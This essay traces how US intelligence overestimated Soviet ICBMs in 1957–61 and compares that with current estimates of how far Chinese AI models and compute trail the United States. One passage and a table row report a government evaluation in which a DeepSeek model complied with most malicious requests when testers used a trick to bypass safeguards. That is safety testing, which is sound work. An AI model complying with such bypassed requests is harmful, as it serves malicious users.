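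By then Sputnik had given the agencies a way to keep believing that Moscow wanted a large force aimed at the United States. They could conclude that it had decided to build missiles instead of bombers. In Kaplan's account, Air Force analysts simply changed the word "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

### Six estimates

The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the first full estimate after Sputnik, projected that the Soviet Union would probably have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready for use at some point between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It could have 100 about a year after that, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* puts the projected date for 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

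The 1957 text said that a "substantial" capability was "arbitrarily defined" as 500 missiles. It also said that the Soviet Union would seek a substantial capability as rapidly as possible, so anyone who combined the two statements would read 500 as a forecast. An August 1958 footnote in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* says that the figures of 100 and 500 measured what the Soviet Union could produce and were not an estimate of what it would need or have.

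The table lists the estimates through the correction. Parkinson and Potter report the count in the fourth column, which comes from American analysis later in the 1960s. From 1960, the agencies counted launchers ready to fire, because a missile in a warehouse was not an immediate threat.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs | Target date | Later count | Dissents on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 | mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 4 to 38 | None |
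| August 1958 | 500 | 1961 or 1962 | 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 | None |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | mid-1961 | 4 | Air Force higher for later years |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | mid-1961 | 4 | Air Force 200; Army and Navy 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | mid-1961 | 4 | Air Force at least 120; State Department 75–125; Army and Navy "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | September 1961 | 4 in mid-1961 | Air Force about 50 |

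Kaplan dates the Army and Navy figure of 50 to February 1960, but the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* shows that the two services then expected about 140. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives 50 as the Army and Navy view, and its other figures match the August estimate. The two services therefore broke with the other agencies only in the summer of 1960, and nearly all the agencies shared the same error for the first two and a half years.

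### Looking for missiles in a very large country

For most of the 1950s no Western intelligence service had a source with access to the Soviet missile program, and foreigners could not visit most of the country. American radar in Turkey helped intelligence agencies follow test flights. The U-2 photographed both main test centres, but it made only 24 flights over the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the missile gap controversy, because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. Analysts expected to find the missiles near railways, because nothing else could move them, but the U-2 had not covered most of the railways.

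In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. It rated four others as possible and none as probable. On 1 May, Gary Powers took off in a U-2 to photograph some of the suspected sites, including Plesetsk in the north. Soviet air defences shot him down, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates, reviewed them for the CIA in 1968. His paper, included in the agency's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), says the estimators had concluded that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not show a lack of deployment. They were right, but they gave the lack of evidence too little weight. If photographs covered a tenth of the places where launch sites might be, there would be a 90% chance of missing a single site, but only about a 12% chance of missing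 all of 20 scattered sites. This calculation fails if all the sites are in areas nobody has photographed, which is more or less what the Air Force argued.

Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, had a better reason to be suspicious. He calculated from American experience that 500 operational missiles would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Work on that scale should have left traces well beyond the launch sites. The Army's intelligence chief made a similar point in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, printed in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. He thought much of the direct evidence was negative and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

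### Reasoning from factories and targets

Analysts had no missiles to count, so they estimated how many Soviet industry could make. They based the low end of the February 1960 range on one factory producing ICBMs and the high end on two, though nobody had seen either factory producing missiles for deployment.

The test flights should have lowered the estimates sooner. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been 15. It correctly gave up the idea of a Soviet crash program and called the pace "deliberate". But it took the slower testing as a sign of delay rather than of a smaller program, so it still expected as many as 400 to 500 missiles and moved the date to late 1962.

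In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the intelligence agencies now based their estimates on what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than on what it could do. Senators suspected that the administration had changed the method to make the gap disappear, and Lyndon Johnson's committees questioned the CIA director, Allen Dulles, about it for hours. The new method was better in principle, but analysts had no access to Soviet plans, so they inferred Soviet intentions partly from the number of missiles needed to destroy American bomber bases. By August they admitted that this number varied too much with their assumptions to be a reliable guide.

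The CIA (1961) explained in a June annex why missiles were harder to estimate than bombers. It had good information on bomber production and bomber units, but for missiles it relied far more on indirect evidence and on ideas about how Soviet planners thought. It could see the missile trends "at best only dimly".

### Why Khrushchev's bluff worked

In August 1957, Moscow truthfully announced its first ICBM test. The December estimate said that earlier Soviet statements of this kind had usually been based on real performance or assured capability.

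This gave Nikita Khrushchev some credibility. On 5 February 1959 he said that the Soviet Union had organized mass production of ICBMs. Proctor and Inlow accepted this as fact in a paper that June. The August 1960 estimate still held that series production had probably begun in early 1959, but conceded that there was no direct evidence of the rate. The Army objected that it had seen no sign of more missiles than the test program needed. The agencies' numbers rested partly on Khrushchev's claims, though he had an obvious motive to exaggerate.

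### The Gaither Report and the analysts at RAND

Eisenhower asked a committee of outside experts, first led by the lawyer Rowan Gaither, to study fallout shelters. The committee broadened its task, and in November 1957 its report, known as the Gaither Report, warned him that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to launch an ICBM attack to which American bombers would be almost completely vulnerable. This worst case assumed early Soviet success and no change in American plans. The report was secret, but newspapers were describing its conclusions within weeks.

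The committee had reason to worry about the bombers. They stood in the open at a limited number of bases, and a fairly small missile force could have destroyed many of them. Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force, made this case to a wider public in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. He wrote that the important question was how much of the American force would survive an attack, not how many missiles each side had.

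Even so, the argument depended on the Soviets having a force of some size. RAND analysts tested their conclusions by assuming an attack with 150 or 250 missiles, which they thought was cautious because the estimates they had read were for 500. By 1960 the Army and Navy were predicting 50. RAND did not know this, because the CIA stopped giving its annual estimates to contractors after 1958, and RAND received only the Air Force's figures. Daniel Ellsberg and his colleagues therefore saw the highest official estimates except those of the bomber command.

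### Who gained from high numbers

The Air Force flew the American bombers and was building the ICBMs. More Soviet missiles meant more targets to hit and more American losses to allow for, which gave the Air Force two reasons to buy more weapons. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, went further than the rest of the service and, by Kaplan's account, gave briefings meant to prove that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

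The Army and Navy had the opposite interest, since a low estimate of the Soviet force would leave more money for them. CIA and Air Force officers discounted their figures partly for that reason. The Navy's analysts also had a poor record, because their chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The low figures were still much closer to the truth, though 50 was twelve times the actual number.

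Budget interests explain the size of the differences between agencies better than they explain the original mistake. The CIA, which did not stand to gain funding for missiles, supported the figure of 500 in 1957. In February 1960 the Air Force's estimate for mid-1961 was 185, well within the range that all the agencies had accepted. It disagreed with them about later years, predicting 640 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1963 when the others predicted 350 to 450, because it believed Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not settle for deterrence.

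British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and made more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs. They started from different assumptions.

### From the Air Force to the campaign

Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator from Missouri, had been secretary of the Air Force and was preparing to run for president. In the summer of 1958 his former assistant, Thomas Lanphier, told him that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Lanphier now worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM. Symington took him to see Dulles on 6 August. Dulles said there had been six tests, and had an Air Force colonel look into Lanphier's claim. The colonel found nothing to support it, and his committee guessed that Lanphier's sources were also counting tests of shorter-range missiles.

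Lanphier had one good argument. In Convair's experience, an ICBM needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it, so six tests did not fit with a force of 100 missiles in 1959 or 1960. He thought the count of tests must be wrong, but over the following months Dulles and his staff slowly concluded that the missile estimate was wrong.

Symington took his complaint to Eisenhower on 29 August. The president answered that Symington's sources could not know everything people higher up knew. He did not mention the U-2 or the radar in Turkey, so Symington could not tell whether he was well informed or complacent. Eisenhower had also asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, so he knew, as his critics did not, how many of its assumptions had failed.

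In October 1959 the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop gave even higher numbers, writing that classified intelligence projected as many as 1,500 Soviet ICBMs by 1963, against 130 American ones. Four months later, even the Air Force predicted only 800 Soviet ICBMs for 1963, including spares. Columns and speeches usually left out the dissents and footnotes that accompanied the estimates, and the public heard mainly from people who thought the official numbers were too low.

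### When Kennedy learned better

Dulles briefed John F. Kennedy in July 1960, and Kennedy continued to campaign on the missile gap. Some writers have concluded that he knew the claim was false. Dwayne Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, suggests comparing Kennedy's speeches before and after the briefing, but points out that the intelligence agencies remained uncertain until well into 1961.

The estimate issued on 1 August 1960 supports Day's caution. The CIA then expected 150 Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961, while American plans made two years earlier called for 65 Atlas missiles in 1961. If Dulles told Kennedy what the CIA believed, Kennedy would have heard that the Soviet Union was likely to be ahead in ICBMs for a time. He would also have had reason to think that the danger was smaller than his party claimed and that experts disagreed about it, but his speeches conveyed neither point.

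Kennedy had good reason to doubt the missile gap within weeks of winning the election, but he had no firm figure for the Soviet force for most of his first year in office. After the election, the scientist Jerome Wiesner told him that the gap was a fiction. In February 1961 Robert McNamara examined satellite photographs himself and then told reporters that he saw no gap, which the official estimates had not yet concluded. On 14 February Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote a note for officials to use in briefing Congress. He called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and said that his staff would have preferred not to give numbers at all. In June the agencies still put the Soviet missile force at 50 to 100. Kennedy did not hear that this was "probably too high" until the start of September, according to the military history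 site Weapons and Warfare.

### The correction

The first successful Corona satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photography than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were less sharp but covered far more ground. They showed no deployed ICBMs. A mission in December gave the first view of a launch site, at Plesetsk. Analysts then needed several more months of clear film to rule out enough of the suspected launch sites on their list.

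On 24 October 1960 a new type of Soviet missile exploded at Tyuratam while being prepared for its first test. The explosion killed many people, including Marshal Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces. The Soviet government said he had died in an air crash, but American analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into Tyuratam and gradually worked out what had happened. Further tests in early 1961 confirmed that the Soviet Union was developing a second generation of ICBMs, which might explain why it had so few of the older ones.

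Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, began spying for the CIA and the British in August 1960. In the spring of 1961 he told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force hardly existed, though he warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. His word alone could not settle the question, but it made the argument that the Soviet force was small easier to take seriously. Inlow's reaction was that after three years of urgent intelligence collection, the evidence for production and deployment "really hadn't been much".

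In satellite photographs from June and July, analysts identified two ICBM complexes and saw that launch sites in the field looked much like those at the test range, so they now knew what to look for. By September they had found five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places they had never suspected, and had ruled out many sites they had suspected earlier. Hyland's panel met again and concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 working launch pads. An NIE of 21 September gave the same upper limit.

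The agencies had good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely areas, so the Air Force could still object. It argued that the first ICBM had done so well in tests that the Soviet Union must have deployed it in "substantial" numbers, and it estimated the force at about 50 missiles. Day says that a satellite mission in late 1961 gave definite proof that the unexplored parts of Siberia were not filled with missiles.

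### Four missiles or twenty-five

Ellsberg later wrote that the corrected figure was four Soviet ICBMs, compared with about forty American ones. The September estimate, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), gives 10 to 25 launchers. The low figure allowed for a few launchers at the test range and at one other complex, perhaps Plesetsk. The high figure allowed for a few more complexes that the satellites might have missed.

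In September 1961, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 missiles. Parkinson and Potter's table, which draws on later analysis, gives four for both mid-1960 and mid-1961. Ellsberg is therefore right about the size of the force but wrong if he means that the September estimate gave that figure. The difference affects how lopsided the balance looked to Kennedy. With 40 American missiles, the ratio was ten to one by the later count and between 1.6 and four to one by the estimate he had.

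The government had two strong reasons to keep the new figure secret. It presented the Corona launches to the public as a scientific program called Discoverer, and the Soviets could have tried harder to hide their sites if they had learned how well the cameras worked. Penkovsky was also still in Moscow, and a confident public statement about Soviet weakness might have led his superiors to look for a spy. The CIA did not circulate his report on the ICBM program more widely until February 1963, after Soviet police arrested him.

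The new estimate stayed secret for four days. On 25 September, Alsop reported in the Washington Post that the maximum estimate had fallen from about 200 Soviet missiles to "well under 50". He had done much to spread the idea of a missile gap and was among the first to announce that it was over. The administration confirmed the American advantage in a speech the following month.

### What the agencies got wrong

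American analysts understood the missile itself fairly well. In 1959 Hyland's panel correctly estimated that the missile weighed about 500,000 pounds and its warhead about 6,000 pounds, though the panel underestimated the thrust. The missile worked and launched Soviet spacecraft for many years.

The missile was much less useful as a weapon. It burned a supercold fuel mixture that crews could not leave in the tanks for long, and each launch site needed a huge amount of equipment. In the September 1961 estimate, the agencies inferred that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and to speed up development of a smaller successor. If that is right, Soviet leaders made this decision in about the same year that the American forecast of their missile force was highest.

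Technical judgment played some part in the error. Stoertz wrote that the tests gave little hint of how hard the missile would be to produce and deploy in quantity. But the August 1958 estimate had already noted "serious logistical and operational problems" with missiles of that size. It did not consider whether Soviet leaders might see the same problems and decide to wait.

The Soviet Union could probably have built many more ICBMs if it had been willing to pay for them. In February 1960 the agencies generally agreed that it had the industrial capacity to put 385 on launchers by mid-1962. It was also building shorter-range missiles in large numbers. The September 1961 estimate put the number of launchers for these at 250 to 300, mostly within range of western Europe. That figure had hardly changed since June, and the satellite photographs strongly supported it. Moscow did build a great many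 missiles aimed at Europe, as expected, but it built fewer than expected aimed at the United States.

The agencies' estimates became more accurate once they knew which missile the Soviet Union meant to build in quantity and could watch the launch sites under construction. In September 1961 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and the later count was 91.

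## Whether estimates of China's AI repeat the missile-gap errors

The missile gap was a claim that the Soviet Union was ahead, and American voters in 1960 feared missiles that did not exist. People who worry about Chinese AI mostly say that it is a few months behind and would pull ahead if American companies slowed down. The Chinese models do exist, so overestimating them does a different kind of damage by making people think the United States has less time than it does.

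Whether the United States would keep its lead in AI through a six-month pause depends on how far behind China is. If China is three months behind and keeps up its pace while American companies pause, it ends up three months ahead. If it is nine months behind, the United States still leads by three months. Published estimates of the gap run from about two months to nine, so people who agree about everything else can still disagree about whether a pause would give up the lead.

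### How far behind the models are

The easiest figure to check comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka compares models' scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first day the public could use a closed model that scored as high and the day the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026.

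By 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind, although it had not changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. The lag also depends on what counts as a release. Customers could use Kimi over the internet from 23 October, and counting to that date gives 52 days. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi had reached the American level "within 93 days", as if Moonshot had needed that long to catch up. Newspaper columns in 1959 similarly left out the footnotes to the missile estimates.

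Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, made the same kind of comparison for hacking alone. The best open-weight model he found was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

AI companies also have estimates of China's AI. Tarun Chhabra and Sasha Baker, who run national security policy at Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, gave theirs in the Freeman Spogli Institute's summer 2026 podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Neither explained how they had arrived at a figure, nor did Graylin when he wrote for the Asia Society that spring.

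The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites one CAISI result: how often DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards. This measures safety rather than skill, so it doesn't show how many months behind DeepSeek was. The same evaluation also compared skills and found American models ahead, most clearly at software engineering and hacking.

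| Date | Source | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CAISI, cited by Anthropic | Malicious requests with a trick to get past safeguards | R1-0528 complied with 94%, American comparison models with 8% |
| Spring 2026 | Graylin | Not given | Two to three months behind |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Other people's estimates | "At least several months" behind |
| Summer 2026 | Chhabra, in the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast | Anthropic's own judgment | Six to nine months behind; about 18 without distillation |
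| Summer 2026 | Baker, in the same podcast | Her "best guess" | About six months behind |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking tests, best open-weight model | Six to seven months behind |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General index, best open-weight model | 93 days behind |

### Why the figures differ

Bauschard asks what it means to lead in AI: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. People who estimate the gap often answer different versions of that question.

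The estimates' different dates explain only part of the spread between them. Chhabra estimated a lag of six to nine months shortly after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, but by Raschka's method Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at launch. One likely reason is that they had different American models in mind. Raschka uses only publicly available models, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chhabra, as an Anthropic official, knows what the company has in its laboratory. Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview two months before the public could buy a comparable model, and counting from the earlier date would lengthen a three-month lag to five months.

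China has unreleased models too. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec points out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* that outsiders know little about them, and the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are beginning to keep their best models proprietary. If that continues, comparisons based on open weights will increasingly compare America's best public model with China's second best, making China look weaker than it is.

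The size of the gap also depends on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index on the day it launched. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53. But Kimi was only level with Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which Raschka used because it puts models from different years on one scale. Six weeks after the launch, EconoTimes reported that Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index. New American models had come out in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis also changes the tests between versions of that index, so the two figures don't show that Kimi suddenly fell back.

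Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every model with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular era. A test that all current models pass, or all fail, will show no gap between them.

It is harder to tell whether the gap is shrinking than headlines suggest. In July, Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who said Kimi K3 could narrow it within "weeks". ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that China was closing it. Raschka's figures for the gap at release fall from 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But these figures cover only three models, and Chhabra said Anthropic's estimate had stayed about the same while new Chinese models came out. A company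 that copies a leader's answers might also do better on familiar tests than on unfamiliar work, in which case its scores would overstate its ability.

Even a correct estimate of the lag in months can be misleading. If AI progress is speeding up, a steady lag in months means a growing difference in ability, as in the earlier example of a six-month lead. But for some purposes a follower doesn't need to be close to the leader. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 studied repairs that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. An attacker could use that model for this even though a better one exists. Chhabra similarly says that a constant gap becomes more worrying once the follower's models pass certain thresholds.

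The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months means almost nothing for armed forces, because they need years to absorb AI. Anthropic's paper, however, says that a government could field a new capability in weeks. Both could be right, since a hacking unit can start using a new model almost at once, but a navy can't rebuild its ships around one that quickly.

### What outsiders can inspect

The missile gap is a poor analogy for Chinese AI in one respect. Outsiders can make mistakes when they test a Chinese model, but they don't have to guess whether it exists. When Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing ICBMs in 1959, no American could examine one. Moonshot's own tests put Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly level with the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Artificial Analysis had published its own score by the time Willison wrote about the launch that evening. Since November, anyone with enough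 hardware has been able to download the model and run other tests.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, argued in *The AI That Wasn't There* (2020) that a country could gain from merely appearing to have powerful AI, because AI abilities are easy to fake and hard for outsiders to check. A general might show visitors a swarm of drones that seems to make its own decisions but is following a script. This is a serious worry for military AI and for any other system that outsiders see only in demonstrations, much as they saw the bombers over Moscow in 1955. It is much less of a worry for a model with public weights, which outsiders can test themselves. A company can still train a model on questions like those in the tests, but testers can write new ones.

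Cummings's point also applies in reverse, since a government could hide a strong system to make its rival relax. China's open-weight models cannot rule this out, because they establish only a minimum for what China can do.

Data centres are harder to inspect than open-weight models but easier than secret ones. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the compute at a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips:

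- They identified the type, size and number of cooling units on each building. More cooling means that the chips inside use more power. Buildings in one zone had too little of it to hold many AI chips, so they left that zone out.
- From the cooling they estimated that the other four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers.
- They looked for signs of use. Colour fringes on the cooling fans showed that these were turning, and one image seemed to show water vapour over a cooling tower. They concluded that three of the four buildings were running.
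- They filled those buildings, on paper, with the chips Huawei had been selling four months before each one opened.

The result was the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times the central figure and eight times the top of the range.

The last step resembles the bomber estimates based on a Moscow factory's floor space. Analysts cannot see the chips inside the buildings, so the estimate would be too low if Huawei had filled them with smuggled Nvidia chips. But Cottier and Bye could see the site operating, and they checked that it would need only a plausible share of the chips Huawei had sold (11 percent of the main type). They also searched for larger sites in China's main data-centre regions and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed it.

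Wider comparisons support the same conclusion. Bogaart and colleagues looked at where the world's AI chips have ended up since 2022. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiplied the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip. Parrack compared the total compute available to the two countries.

| Date | Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
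| September 2026 | Somala and Bye | Total computing power of the chips each company makes | Huawei about 1/25 of Nvidia |
| October 2026 | Parrack | AI compute of each country | United States ahead about 9 to 1 |
| November 2026 | Bogaart and colleagues | Share of the world's AI compute delivered since 2022 | United States 72%, China about 10% |
| November 2026 | Cottier and Bye | Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2 | Horinger about 7% of Colossus 2 |

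These figures agree quite well, but they omit the computers that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which photographs of Chinese territory would not show. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October that China would get the equivalent of about 1 million H100s this way in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the estimate for Horinger.

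A government can still track rented compute by asking the owners of those data centres who their customers are, which the CIA could not do with Soviet railways. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Washington and the American AI companies moved in November to close off rented compute, smuggled chips and distillation at the same time. If they succeed, the forecast of 2.8 million will be much too high and the gap between the models may grow.

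### Reading power stations as a plan

In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. It called the difference an "electron gap" and asked for help in building 100 gigawatts a year. The phrase resembles Kennedy's "missile gap", which also described a rival as ahead and Washington as needing to build, though OpenAI may not have intended the parallel.

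Unlike the missile gap, the energy gap is real. Chhabra says that China is adding seven or eight times as much energy as the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) still used OpenAI's term a year later.

But a gigawatt is only potential compute. Forecasting China's AI from its power stations risks repeating the error of the 1958 missile estimate, which mistook what a country could produce for what it would have. Such a forecast assumes that China can get the chips and that it wants to use the power for AI. The first assumption is doubtful for now. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it lacked the compute to serve them. Cheap power still helps somewhat, since Huawei's chips need more electricity than Nvidia's for the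 same work.

Chips are the better measure of what China could do, and here its position is almost the reverse of the Soviet Union's in 1957. Soviet industry could have built many more ICBMs than it did, so analysts who started from industrial capacity produced alarmingly high estimates. The same method gives a reassuring estimate for China, because Chinese industry can make only a small fraction of the compute that American companies buy. Huawei recently brought forward its plans for new chips, but Somala and Bye still think it is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

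Low estimates of China's AI capacity need as much scrutiny as high ones. Anthropic's paper cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, which matches Somala and Bye's figure of one twenty-fifth. Both calculations may rely on Huawei's announced plans, so they may not confirm each other independently. The two methods that produced estimates of 500 Soviet bombers had the same weakness.

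China's five-year plan of March 2026, like its AI Plus plan, gives little sign of a rush to AGI. It says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, according to Transformer's history of the race narrative, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Beijing has also made companies ask permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and in the spring Graylin cited the US commerce secretary as suggesting that none had been sold. Beijing would be unlikely to turn down those chips if it wanted the best possible model by next year, but it might if it cared more about independence from American suppliers.

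All this is some evidence against a state program to build AGI, but it is a poor guide to what Chinese companies will produce. According to Graylin, neither the American nor the Chinese government had much idea of what DeepSeek had achieved before its model became famous in January 2025. American analysts could not have learned of it from the Chinese government's plans.

### Who gains from which estimate

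Some AI companies, like the Air Force in the 1950s, have had a reason to make a rival look strong, according to examples given by Transformer. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official eventually decided that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that regulation could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

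OpenAI still uses the argument about China for many purposes. It mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and did so in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

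The incentives are less straightforward than they were in 1960, however. Anthropic wants tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would hurt competitors that sell similar models for far less. Yet Chhabra puts China six to nine months behind, rather than saying, as the Air Force would have, that it has nearly caught up. Graylin, who thinks Washington exaggerates the race, puts the gap at two to three months. The dispute over export controls probably explains these estimates. Anthropic can cite a large American lead as evidence that the controls work and should be expanded, while Graylin, who wants them narrowed, can cite a small lead as evidence that they have failed. Chhabra may also have a personal stake, since Transformer, citing WIRED, names him among the officials behind the 2022 controls.

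The frightening part of Anthropic's paper is its forecast, which describes two versions of 2028. In the first, Washington closes the loopholes and secures a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the second, it does nothing, and Chinese companies catch up or overtake. Forecasts leave an author more freedom than measurements do. The paper makes a reasonable argument that more chips would make Chinese models better. It gives much less support for the idea that those models would reach the frontier by 2028, given that it projects Huawei's output falling from 4 to 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027.

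Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it wants to sell chips to China. It has called export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. Officials are more likely to agree if they are calm about Chinese AI. But in November 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, though he soon softened this to say that China was just behind. An alarming estimate can also help a chip seller if the conclusion is that controls only push customers toward Huawei.

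Other people benefit from less alarming estimates of China's AI, perhaps including Graylin, given his career in business with China. Restrictions on cheap Chinese models would hurt American firms that build on them, such as Cursor, which made a coding model from Kimi K2.5. Campaigners for slower AI development need China to be far enough behind for the United States to slow down safely. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks that has also paid for much of the research on AI policy in Washington.

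Nearly everyone who offers an estimate of China's AI has some reason to prefer it. The Army and Navy had reasons to prefer theirs too, yet they came closest to the truth about Soviet missiles. An interest is therefore a reason to ask how an estimate was made, but it doesn't prove the estimate wrong. In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Singh (2026) goes too far in saying that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning. Raschka and Epoch AI are outside them, and anyone who doubts their figures can repeat the work. Outsiders can't do the same for Chhabra's claim that the lead would be about 18 months without distillation, because they can't measure how much distillation helps.

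### The surprise of January 2025

The best-known recent mistake about Chinese AI was an underestimate. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, said the United States was two or three years ahead of China, even though he had chaired a national commission that warned about China's progress in 2021. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether good AI needed so many chips.

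By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, counting from OpenAI's first release of o1. Six months earlier, Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, had been only 71 days behind at its release. R1 shocked people because a Chinese company had made it, and with few chips by American standards.

Some of them then made the opposite mistake. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million. It said at the time that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it for the whole cost of matching OpenAI. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody really used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for. If they are right, the Chinese models of 2026 deserved more attention than R1, which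 caused the panic.

People also quickly used DeepSeek to argue for things they already wanted. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said it proved Trump was right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI.

American estimates of the Soviet Union were also wrong in both directions, since the atomic bomb of 1949 came sooner than expected and the missiles came later. The cases people remember will affect whether they expect the next estimate of China to be too high, as in the missile gap, or too low, as in 1949 and January 2025. They still need to look at the evidence for that estimate.

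### Vagle's comparison and the reply to it

Vagle thinks people who expect China to win if America slows down misjudge what China can do. The best evidence for this is America's lead in compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. He reckons this makes American research about 1.9 times as fast when the models are equally good, because researchers can't simply divide their work among more machines. The American company could then match Chinese progress with only part of its compute and use the rest for safety. Even if the models were equally good, the United States could run nine times as many copies.

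Distillation also supports Vagle's case, which complicates the argument of people who cite it as a reason to hurry. Chhabra says that distillation cannot take a follower all the way to the frontier. If Chinese companies owe as much to American models as he thinks, an American slowdown would leave them with less to copy. They could close the gap by copying, but to pass American companies they would have to do their own research, with less compute than those companies have. Baker, however, thinks that Chinese researchers would have built very capable models without any copying.

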